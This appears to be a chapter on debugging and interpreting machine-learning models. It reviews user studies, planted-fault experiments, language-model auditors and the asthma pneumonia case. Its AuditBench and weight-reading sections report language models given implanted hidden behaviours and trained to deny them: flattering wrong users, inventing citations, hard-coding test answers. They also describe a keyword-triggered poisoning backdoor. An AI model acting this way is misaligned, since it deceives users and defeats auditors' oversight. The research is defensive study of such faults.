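An operation count treats every step as equally hard. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied different kinds of complexity separately. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and told participants that a machine learning system had worked out what various aliens liked to eat, or which medicines suited them. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables for certain combinations of weather and mood. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to use the rules.

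Across six experiments, the kinds of complexity had very different costs:

- **New concepts.** Some rules depended on a combination of conditions that recurred elsewhere in the set. Each additional combination added about 6 seconds to the response time, so going from one to five added about 24 seconds.
- **Length.** Each extra rule added about 1 second, and each extra item in a rule's recommendation about 2 seconds. These effects were statistically significant in only one of the two settings.
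- **Repetition.** Mentioning the same condition in more rules had no significant effect.

Lage and colleagues expected people to be faster when a recurring combination had its own name and definition, but people were slower, by about 8 seconds for recipes and 13 for medicines. This complicates the idea in Miller's article on memory that people cope with complexity by grouping items into chunks. A chunk may have to be familiar before it saves any effort. The result does not count directly against concept bottleneck models, which can use concepts their users already know, such as bone spurs for a radiologist. But developers who invent and name intermediate scores may slow their users down.

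None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. Only 367 of the 900 recruits remained in the analysis. The experiments therefore measure how much complexity slows down people who can already read the rules, and it may still cause errors among people who can't or who are in a hurry.

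Participants took longer and made more mistakes on what-if questions than when computing a single answer, probably because they worked through the rules twice. In the study by Slack and colleagues, people answered the what-if question much faster than the first question, but they could see their earlier calculations. Whether a what-if question is easier than a full simulation seems to depend partly on whether those calculations are visible.

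For mathematical formulas, the type of operation matters much more than length. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, many of them from universities and an online mathematics forum. The multiple-choice questions asked for a formula's output or for how it behaved as one variable changed. From the answers, the researchers fitted a score that combines correctness with confidence:

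score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations nested directly in one another)

Adding "+ x" to a formula adds two symbols and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the cosine of the formula lowers the score by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the formula was already a sine. The fitted score explains only about half of the variation in the answers, but it still suggests that penalizing length alone would favor some short formulas that people find very hard to read.

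The layout of a model also affects how well people understand it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and rules based on weighted sums in a credit-scoring task. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and preferred them. A table and a tree can represent exactly the same model, so a model's interpretability depends partly on how it is presented. But full tables grow too quickly for this advantage to extend beyond small models.

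### Following a model and catching its mistakes

Computing a model's answer helps with debugging only if people then notice the wrong ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated apartment prices in one New York neighborhood with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, along with the model's predicted price. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and the screen either showed its coefficients or hid them. The two-input model was

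price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so an apartment of 750 square feet with one bathroom came to $840,000. The eight-input model used the same numbers for bathrooms and floor area, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception described below. Any difference in behavior therefore came almost entirely from how they presented the model.

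The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. After ten practice apartments, each person priced twelve new ones. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the real price themselves.

People who could see the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected. Those who could see all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even the people who saw no formula. On the ten ordinary apartments, people did not follow the visible two-input model any more closely than the eight-input black box. With either model, their adjustments to its predictions made the estimates less accurate on average.

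The last two apartments had odd layouts. One was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-input model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-input model at about $1.10 million. The other was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which both models priced at about $1.5 million. For the invented apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. For the real one, the two groups did not differ significantly in how close they stayed to the model's price, although a later analysis found that people who had seen the coefficients estimated the sale price less accurately. People without any model estimated it more accurately than people with one.

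A second experiment, with 750 people, divided all the prices by ten to match those of typical American homes. The results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain them.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they learned there would be a model, and then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how well people corrected the odd predictions. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the eight-input black box. It also didn't change when the researchers relabeled the black box as a human expert.

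Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why the third experiment's results differed from those of the first two. One is anchoring: in the first two experiments, participants made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen, and people who knew the formula had guessed a high number. In the third, they saw their own earlier estimate instead. The other is information overload. The coefficients may take up so much attention that people overlook the three bathrooms, whereas pricing the apartment on their own first makes them look at it.

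The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, removed the step of guessing the model's prediction. Half the participants also saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula still stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation. The message led people to depart further from the model's price, and it nearly removed the difference between the groups. No difference remained for the 726-square-foot apartment, while a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, still showed a weaker difference in the same direction that was no longer significant.

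This fits the overload explanation but does not prove it. The researchers did not track where people looked, and the message supplied the observation that overloaded people were supposed to have missed. Seeing the arithmetic may instead have made the price seem justified, and a warning would have helped in that case too. Either way, the practical advice is similar. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. In the hospital example, a busy doctor might correctly redo the sum for the 80-year-old and still overlook a blood pressure of 0, so an automatic alert for impossible readings could help more than showing the formula.

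Noticing one wrong price as a user is a different task from searching for a bug as a developer. The participants were laypeople paid between $1.00 and $2.50 for a short online task. They could not try other inputs or inspect the training data, and nobody asked them what was wrong with the formula.

The researchers' own task was closer to a developer's. They designed the odd apartments by reading the coefficients, which showed that the model would add $350,000 for another bathroom even if the floor area stayed the same. They write that this kind of debugging would have been harder with a black box. So the formula that hindered people trying to price an apartment helped the researchers find a weakness in the model. The evidence that it helped is only an anecdote about a few experts, with no control group. Studies of data scientists and clinicians, and experiments that plant a bug in the model,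 address the developer's task more directly.

### When a black box seems less confusing

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies, each with 168 participants who had some experience of the field in which the models made predictions. In one, people who worked in schools saw models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail. In the other, people who worked in real estate saw models that predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear model, and one black box, a random forest that combines the answers of many trees. Some participants also received a feature attribution for the black box from SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method.

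Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house and name the input that mattered most to the model overall. On average, they did about equally well with black boxes and interpretable models, with no significant difference on either task. In both studies, they rated the interpretable models as more confusing. People who saw the tree did worst at naming the most important input, often choosing the one in the first question. Like Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, Bell and colleagues suspect that extra information can overwhelm people.

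The comparison is only limited evidence against interpretable models. Everyone, including the people with a black box, had read an overview of how important each input was, so they could answer the second question without a diagram or a formula. Some also misunderstood that question and named the input that mattered most for the particular student or house. A real difference may also have failed to reach statistical significance, especially since each person answered each question only once per model.

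Bell and colleagues conclude that users can understand what a black box does without understanding how it works. This may be enough for a school administrator who wants to know which students a system will flag. Neither task tested whether people could trace a wrong prediction to its source, as a developer must.

The study also found that the best black box was sometimes more accurate than the best interpretable model. Among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, 85% of the black box's positive predictions were correct, compared with 78% for the interpretable model. But the random forest that participants saw also scored 78%, so they were not shown the most accurate model.

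### Language models as explainers and as test subjects

Language models can describe their own reasoning in sentences, which are much easier to read than coefficients. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these descriptions help people predict a model's answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, by then an old model, and predicted its answer to a related question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might be followed by "Do some birds fly?" They made their predictions first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

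The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers in 700. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy may come partly from seeing the question a second time. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible but irrelevant detail. Raising confidence with hardly any gain in accuracy is bad for debugging, because it gives people less reason to keep looking.

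Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker one by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. Part of these gains may have come from the models answering more questions when given explanations, because they were allowed to decline to guess. On the questions that people had also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Testing only the language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

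Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a further problem with using language models as substitutes for people. The language models had to predict the outputs of a classifier, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a language model that always gave the true profession would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given only the task and the names of the categories. They apparently solved the task themselves and made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations barely changed their predictions.

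Bad explanations could therefore score as well as good ones. Two methods both scored 0.712 on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One described the classifier's main concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while the other gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against dentistry.

An earlier remedy was to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the language model had to learn from the explanations what each label meant. Poché and colleagues showed that this favors explanations that reveal the hidden names. A trivial explanation that only linked each label to its profession beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this explanation as a baseline, using more of the classifier's mistakes as test cases, and comparing several language models. People can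 also answer from their own knowledge when they recognize the subject, which is why Lage and colleagues used fictional aliens and Slack and colleagues used meaningless inputs.

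## Experiments with planted faults

Researchers test debugging itself, not just whether people can follow a model, by planting a known bug in the model and checking whether a person, an explanation method or an AI system can detect it. Because they know what the bugs are, they can count how many are missed, and if they include sound models, they can also count false alarms. However, researchers can plant only bugs they have already thought of, and they tend to plant large ones.

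### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo and colleagues planted four bugs in image classifiers and examined heat maps from 15 feature attribution methods. Each bug affected the training data, the model or the inputs at the time of use. To create a shortcut, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs on pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

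The heat maps revealed this bug fairly well. The researchers scored each map's similarity to a reference map, where 1 means identical. The scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 when the reference took into account the method's own map of the empty background. When the reference was an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

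The other three bugs were harder to see:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. The heat map of a mislabeled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the same picture with its correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99), so it would not tell a developer which labels to check.
- **Reset parameters.** They reset a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output end. Several methods went on producing nearly the same map, although resetting those layers ruins the network's predictions.
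- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on everyday photographs. Some of the maps looked like those from a network trained on clothing, even though most methods ranked the pixels in an unrelated order.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, a model's breed predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. A sound model got a median rating of 3 or 4, depending on the method, and a model trained on wrong labels got 1 or 2. The testers also rejected the model with a reset layer and the one that faced unfamiliar breeds. They rejected all three faulty models mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and paid little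 attention to the heat maps.

For the model with a shortcut, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers said the heat map did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the model. So people were least decisive about the one bug the heat maps showed clearly. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people can recognize dogs without help and might rely more on heat maps in a task they know nothing about.

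A sky behind every bird is also easy to spot once someone thinks to look for it. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation for users who do not know which shortcut to look for: feature attributions, concept-based explanations, and rankings of training examples by their influence on a prediction. All three were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. The attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in networks that did not rely on one.

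Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) partly disagree. In *Explainer Divergence Scores*, they object that the earlier scores are hard to interpret and do not allow a fair comparison between methods. They measured how much information the explanations carry about a network's reliance on a shortcut, and often found a substantial amount, though people frequently could not perceive it. The two findings are compatible. A program might learn to tell the heat maps of faulty networks from those of sound ones even where a radiologist sees no difference. However, it would need examples of both, and someone would already have to suspect the shortcut to produce them.

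### Concepts that a person can strike out

With a concept bottleneck model, the tester reads words instead of colored pixels. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let a person review the concepts behind a model's answers and strike out any that should not affect them, such as "bamboo" in a bird classifier.

As with a suspect input in an additive model, deleting the concept is not enough, because the model can use related concepts instead. Enouen and Galhotra therefore use the marks to identify the training images that involve the unwanted concept, then retrain the model with methods that weaken the link between that concept and the answer. On image collections with known shortcuts, this reduced the models' reliance on the unwanted concepts more than earlier retraining methods did, with both human and simulated feedback.

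The gain depends on the model having a named concept for the shortcut. A person can remove the concept "bamboo", but cannot remove a hospital's marker that the network has used to infer "fluid in the lung", because the marker has no named concept of its own.

### An AI audit of 32 stroke models

The tester can also be a language model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September. They trained four kinds of model on records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The models used 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and either death or dependency at six months. Two of the four, a logistic regression with curves for some inputs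 and an explainable boosting machine (EBM), are additive models that a person could read. The others were boosted trees and neural networks.

They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models, 24 in all:

- In one copy, the model underestimated the risk of a subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom, by 1 on the log-odds scale. That turns a risk of 50% into 27%. The subgroups contained 6% to 13% of the patients.
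- In another, an established risk factor worked backwards, so that drowsiness, for example, might lower the predicted risk of death.
- In the last, the log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

Astra audited all 32 models three times each without seeing their formulas or weights. It could only write code that submitted invented patients and returned the predictions. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws but did include looking for problems of exactly these three kinds. It also had to write a surrogate for each model and list any relationships that one would not expect from medical knowledge.

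Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so they amount to 24 independent cases, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The planted flaw was first in the list of problems in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

The lists were long, however. Across all runs Astra reported 1,132 problems, and their number varied greatly with the kind of model:

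| Kind of model | C statistic of the clean models | Fit of Astra's surrogates (R²) | Problems reported per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.995 | 1.5 |
| Neural network | 0.789 to 0.791 | 0.941 | 4.1 |
| Boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.977 | 19.0 |
| EBM | 0.794 | 0.990 | 22.5 |

Before the runs, Liu and Yang wrote a program to check each report against the model, and they expected at most 10% of the reports to fail. Of the 1,089 reports the program could check, 655 (60%) failed. Most of these described real effects that were too small to pass, because the check required an average effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Of the failed reports, 409 described smaller steps in the boosted trees and EBMs, which predict in steps by design. The median size of these steps was 0.15, enough to move a risk of 50% to about 54%. Three reports of subgroups also described real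 effects that were too small, and another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of patients but not of patients on average. Liu and Yang could not find what the remaining 164 reports described, 15% of all checkable reports, anywhere in the models.

This would leave a hospital with a lot of work, as the runs on sound models show. In 21 of those 24 runs, Astra listed at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 it was not in the model. So although Astra nearly always lists a planted flaw first, a developer can't tell from the list whether a model has a serious flaw.

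Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script that, like Astra, used only queries. It did better on both counts, finding all 24 flaws with no failed reports. They explain that the comparison is uneven. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote the script, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. The script also measured problems in the same way as the check, so its reports were almost bound to pass. Astra had to design its own search and draw on its own medical knowledge.

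Rudin objects that a surrogate must differ from its black box somewhere. Astra's surrogates matched theirs very closely, with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they had a median of 128 terms, too many to take in at a glance. A 42-term surrogate that Liu and Yang fitted for comparison reached 0.959, so Astra's were more faithful but harder to read.

Even a correct description of a model can mislead someone about patients, because most of the unexpected relationships in a flexible model are noise it has learned, and an accurate auditor reports those too. Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A conventional statistical scan produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. After Liu and Yang discarded candidates that failed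 a check on the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the scan.

Liu and Yang list several further limits. They tested one language model on one dataset. The dataset is public and much studied, so Astra may already have been exposed to some of the trial's results. The planted flaws were artificial and large. Liu and Yang chose the categories for the failed reports after seeing the results. Above all, the instructions named the kinds of problem to look for, so the study does not show what Astra would find without that guidance.

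### Whether a language model can read the weights

People can't read a neural network's weights the way they read a scoring system, but a language model might be able to. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) claimed that the best language models can "natively" read and write weights. If that were generally true, an AI could inspect models that are black boxes to people. In their opening example, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a small network, with no tools, and correctly named the video game that the network had learned to play. They also reported that Astra had repaired a small language model by changing 0.016% of its weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

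Critics replied within days that these were different abilities. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) includes a table of the experiments, which shows that Astra worked from raw weights alone only on small networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model it could write code, and for the mathematics repair it could also run the model on practice problems. In one failure directly relevant to debugging, Astra could not tell which of two small language models flattered its users when it could analyze only their weights. Once it could see the models' internal attention patterns on sample texts, it was right three times out of three. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) adds that some of the experiments cover thousands of trials while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

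Even the game result may require less insight than it seems to. The first layer of those networks connects directly to the squares of the board, and the instructions labeled the inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of code to turn that layer into a heat map, and argues that a person could recognize most of the games from it.

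Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed the main result in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and then looked for its limits. Astra named the game in all 12 attempts but fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so its answers depended on the weights. They also trained networks on three games of their own. In one, moles pop up from nine holes and the player hits them by not pressing anything. Astra located all nine holes but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. It therefore missed what the actions do, which is what an auditor would most need to know.

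Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models and told it that someone had poisoned one of them, so that a secret keyword made it produce gibberish. Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs when the poison was part of the training from the start, and in 7 of 10 when it was added at the end, which is not clearly better than guessing. It never identified the keyword or described the effect, so its answers didn't show what to repair.

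One type of network turned out to be fully readable. Astra itself wrote a network to play the game Breakout. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and they encoded a simple plan of working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there. Two language models, which could analyze the weights with code but could not run the network, each translated it into a short program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network was readable because Astra had built it with few connections and a purpose for each unit, not because it was small. Training does not normally produce such networks.

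Familiar data can also make a model seem better at reading weights than it is. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. For one trained on a well-known dataset of small photographs, Claude named the dataset and all ten categories. Ahmed then shuffled the order of the categories in a similar network. Claude still found the divide between vehicles and animals in the weights, but it assigned the categories by their usual order and misnamed all nine pairs that it interpreted. It also described a satellite-image classifier, which was 99.57% accurate, as a classifier of animal photographs, and mistook the output for trees for one for frogs. Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, without giving Claude any tools.

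In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) separated seeing the weights from being able to calculate, which the original claim had combined. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Given the weights but no tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but in only four of six on networks of 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. It did equally well whether the tool contained the weights or only returned predictions.

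They also planted a realistic bias in the labels. In the simulated records, many deaths among women farmers over 65 went unrecorded, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra found the affected group in all six runs with the tool, including three without the weights, and raised one false alarm in six runs on an unbiased network. It succeeded because the bias affected one group, whose predicted risk was much lower than the patients' other characteristics implied. If the records had missed the same share of deaths in every group, Astra would have had no such contrast to find.

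### Language models with hidden behaviors

A language model accepts any text, so a tester can't survey its behavior as they could with a stroke-risk model that takes 25 inputs and returns one number. Tools that look inside a language model might therefore matter more. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 versions of an open language model. Each had one of 14 implanted behaviors, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations on AI safety, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had also trained the models not to admit the behavior when asked.

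The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in each condition it received one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were black-box tools, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, collected the replies and passed them on to the investigator. When the investigator had to write the prompts for the same techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and it often did not use the techniques.

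The white-box tools, which read or alter the network's internal activity, raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by an average of 3.8 percentage points on the hardest. A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty had the lowest overall success rate, 22.3%, partly because the altered models produced false confessions, which led the investigator to look for faults the models did not have.

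Some white-box tools supplied useful clues. One model responded skeptically to proposals to regulate AI, and the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs when it could see which internal features were active, because several of them concerned regulation and government. With either of two black-box tools, however, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Another model's hidden behavior was to fake solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Its active features related to programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior.

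The scoring allows ten guesses, so it provides little information about false alarms, which were the main weakness of the stroke audits. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that faults planted by such narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that develop during ordinary training, and that their main results are for a single base model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd replies that language models gave to real users' requests, rather than implanted behaviors. They had an AI agent vary each request to find out what caused the reply. In one example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a program. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but it could return numbers above "max", such as 11 when "max" was 10 and "min" was 2. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made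 the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

The researchers then showed a second AI agent the original conversation and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would alter the behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or named features. All three had helped in earlier experiments with implanted behaviors, but none improved the predictions here. This held for two models under test and for agents from three companies. The tools' output usually included both the feature of the request and the odd behavior, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behavior.

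The agents were not allowed to try the change themselves, since that would have revealed the answer. But a developer can get the answer by renaming two inputs and running the model 30 times, without looking inside the network.

### Finding a fault without seeing inside

These experiments suggest that a model can be debugged without being transparent. In the stroke study, Astra and the script found nearly every planted flaw by querying the model for predictions, and access to the weights, where available, added little or nothing. The experiments don't support using heat maps either, because the successful audits relied on testing the model rather than on a separate explanation of its reasoning.

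The stroke models were well suited to such experiments because 21 of their 25 inputs are yes-or-no facts, which form only 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three. A computer can test all of these combinations in moments, so a flaw that depends on two or three facts is likely to be found. An X-ray has no comparable list of facts to test. Someone with query access could paste a marker onto an image of healthy lungs and see whether the prediction changes, but they would have to think of markers first. If the model were written as an additive model with the marker as an input, a reader could see the same fault without having thought of markers.

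The one flaw that Astra missed in the stroke study was in a logistic regression for death, where Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visual and spatial disorder that stroke can cause. The effect was the smallest of those they reversed, at 0.29 on the log-odds scale. This input has a single weight in the model, so a neurologist reading the printed formula might have caught the flaw, because the weight would have been about −0.29 where they expect a positive number. But nobody in the study read a printed formula. Liu and Yang included two kinds of model that people can read, but hid them behind the same query tool as the others, so we can't tell from their results whether readers would have found more flaws than Astra did or raised fewer false alarms. None of the other experiments made that comparison either.

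Repair was the weakest part of the AI results. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, fixing and writing weights, concludes that language models can write small working networks but lack the precision to patch faulty ones. In their simulated study, Liu and Yang told Astra which group's predicted risk was too low and asked it to edit the weights so that the group's log-odds rose by exactly 1.6 and everyone else's stayed the same. A smooth network cannot do this perfectly. Astra chose to minimize the largest error for any patient, so it added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds, which corrected only half of the group's error and made the predictions wrong for everyone else. With a stated tolerance and the calculation tool, it raised the group's log-odds by nearly 1.5 but still shifted other patients' by an average of 0.2. A short script did slightly better. In an additive model with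 a term for this group, the same repair requires changing one number.

A developer who knows the affected group can also correct a black-box network without access to its weights, by adding 1.6 to the predicted log-odds of any woman farmer over 65. This rule doesn't change anyone else's predictions. But if the hospital later completes its records and retrains the network, the rule itself becomes a bug, because it will add 1.6 to predictions that are already correct.

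## Faults found in real projects

In a real project, unlike an experiment with planted faults, nobody has a list of what is wrong, so the evidence comes from accounts by people who came across a fault. The best-known account concerns pneumonia and involves both readable models and a black box trained for the same task.

### The rule about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s, about 11% of whom died in the hospital. Each record had 46 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained eight kinds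 of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

The models performed about equally well on the measure that mattered to the doctors. Cooper and colleagues used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of them died. When they selected about 30% of the test patients, roughly 1,300 people, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died, regardless of the model used.

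*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the eight methods, which learned if-then rules. When the program counted a death in the low-risk group and an unnecessary warning as equally bad, it put 4,305 of the test patients in that group, and 422 of them died. When it counted the death as 30 times as bad, it put only 1,521 patients there, and 15 died. Accuracy fell from 90% to 45%, but the second version was much safer for choosing whom to send home.

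This program also produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described it in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neither of the 1990s papers mentions it, so the account depends on the memory of people who took part, including Caruana, who had helped train the neural network.

The team's doctors thought the pattern was real. As Caruana recalled in the 2017 AAAS talk, they reasoned that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk cases and often send them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

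Such a pattern can accurately describe the patients in the records and still be dangerous to use in deciding treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records correctly learns that their recorded death rate is 5%. If doctors then send home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%, the death rate among asthmatic patients rises to 20%.

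Held-out records from the same hospitals would not reveal the error, because the asthmatic patients in those records also had intensive care. Records from another hospital would not reveal it either if its doctors treated asthma the same way. This makes the error harder to detect than the X-ray marker, which external validation can expose. The asthma prediction fails only once someone acts on it, and Lipton cites it as an example of a model whose use would invalidate it. The same prediction would be correct for an insurer, as Caruana pointed out, because setting aside money for future claims doesn't change anyone's treatment.

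The researchers already knew about the general problem from thinking about where the data came from, without reading any model. All the patients in the database had been in the hospital, and Ambrosino and colleagues warned that any model trained on it assumes that people at low risk there would also be at low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues repeated the warning and added that the ideal experiment, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, would be unethical. The asthma rule identified a particular group for whom the assumption was probably false.

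### Why the team rejected the neural network

The neural network had presumably learned the same thing about asthma. The team could have tried to correct that by retraining it without asthmatic patients, removing asthma from the inputs, or relabeling the asthmatic patients as deaths. They decided against using the network because they had no way to find out what else was wrong with it. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, the network might have recommended sending them home, and nobody would have known.

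The team used logistic regression instead of the neural network. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma effect, but someone could change the weight from negative to zero or to a positive number. It performed worse than the neural network on one pneumonia dataset, with a C statistic of 0.77 against 0.86. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

The asthma case is weaker evidence for small models than its fame suggests. Cooper and colleagues report that the rule-based models had between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204. Each rule counted as a weighted vote for or against survival, so hardly anyone could have worked out a prediction by hand. A reader could still understand each rule separately, which was enough to notice the one about asthma. Deleting that rule would not have guaranteed safe predictions for asthmatic patients, because other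 rules could still have outweighed the ones that indicated danger.

### The same patients, read as curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the 14,199 patients, with 46 single-input curves and 10 terms for pairs of inputs. Its C statistic was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The model showed the asthma effect again, as well as the chest pain effect that the rules had missed. Chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted further investigation before anyone edited the curves.

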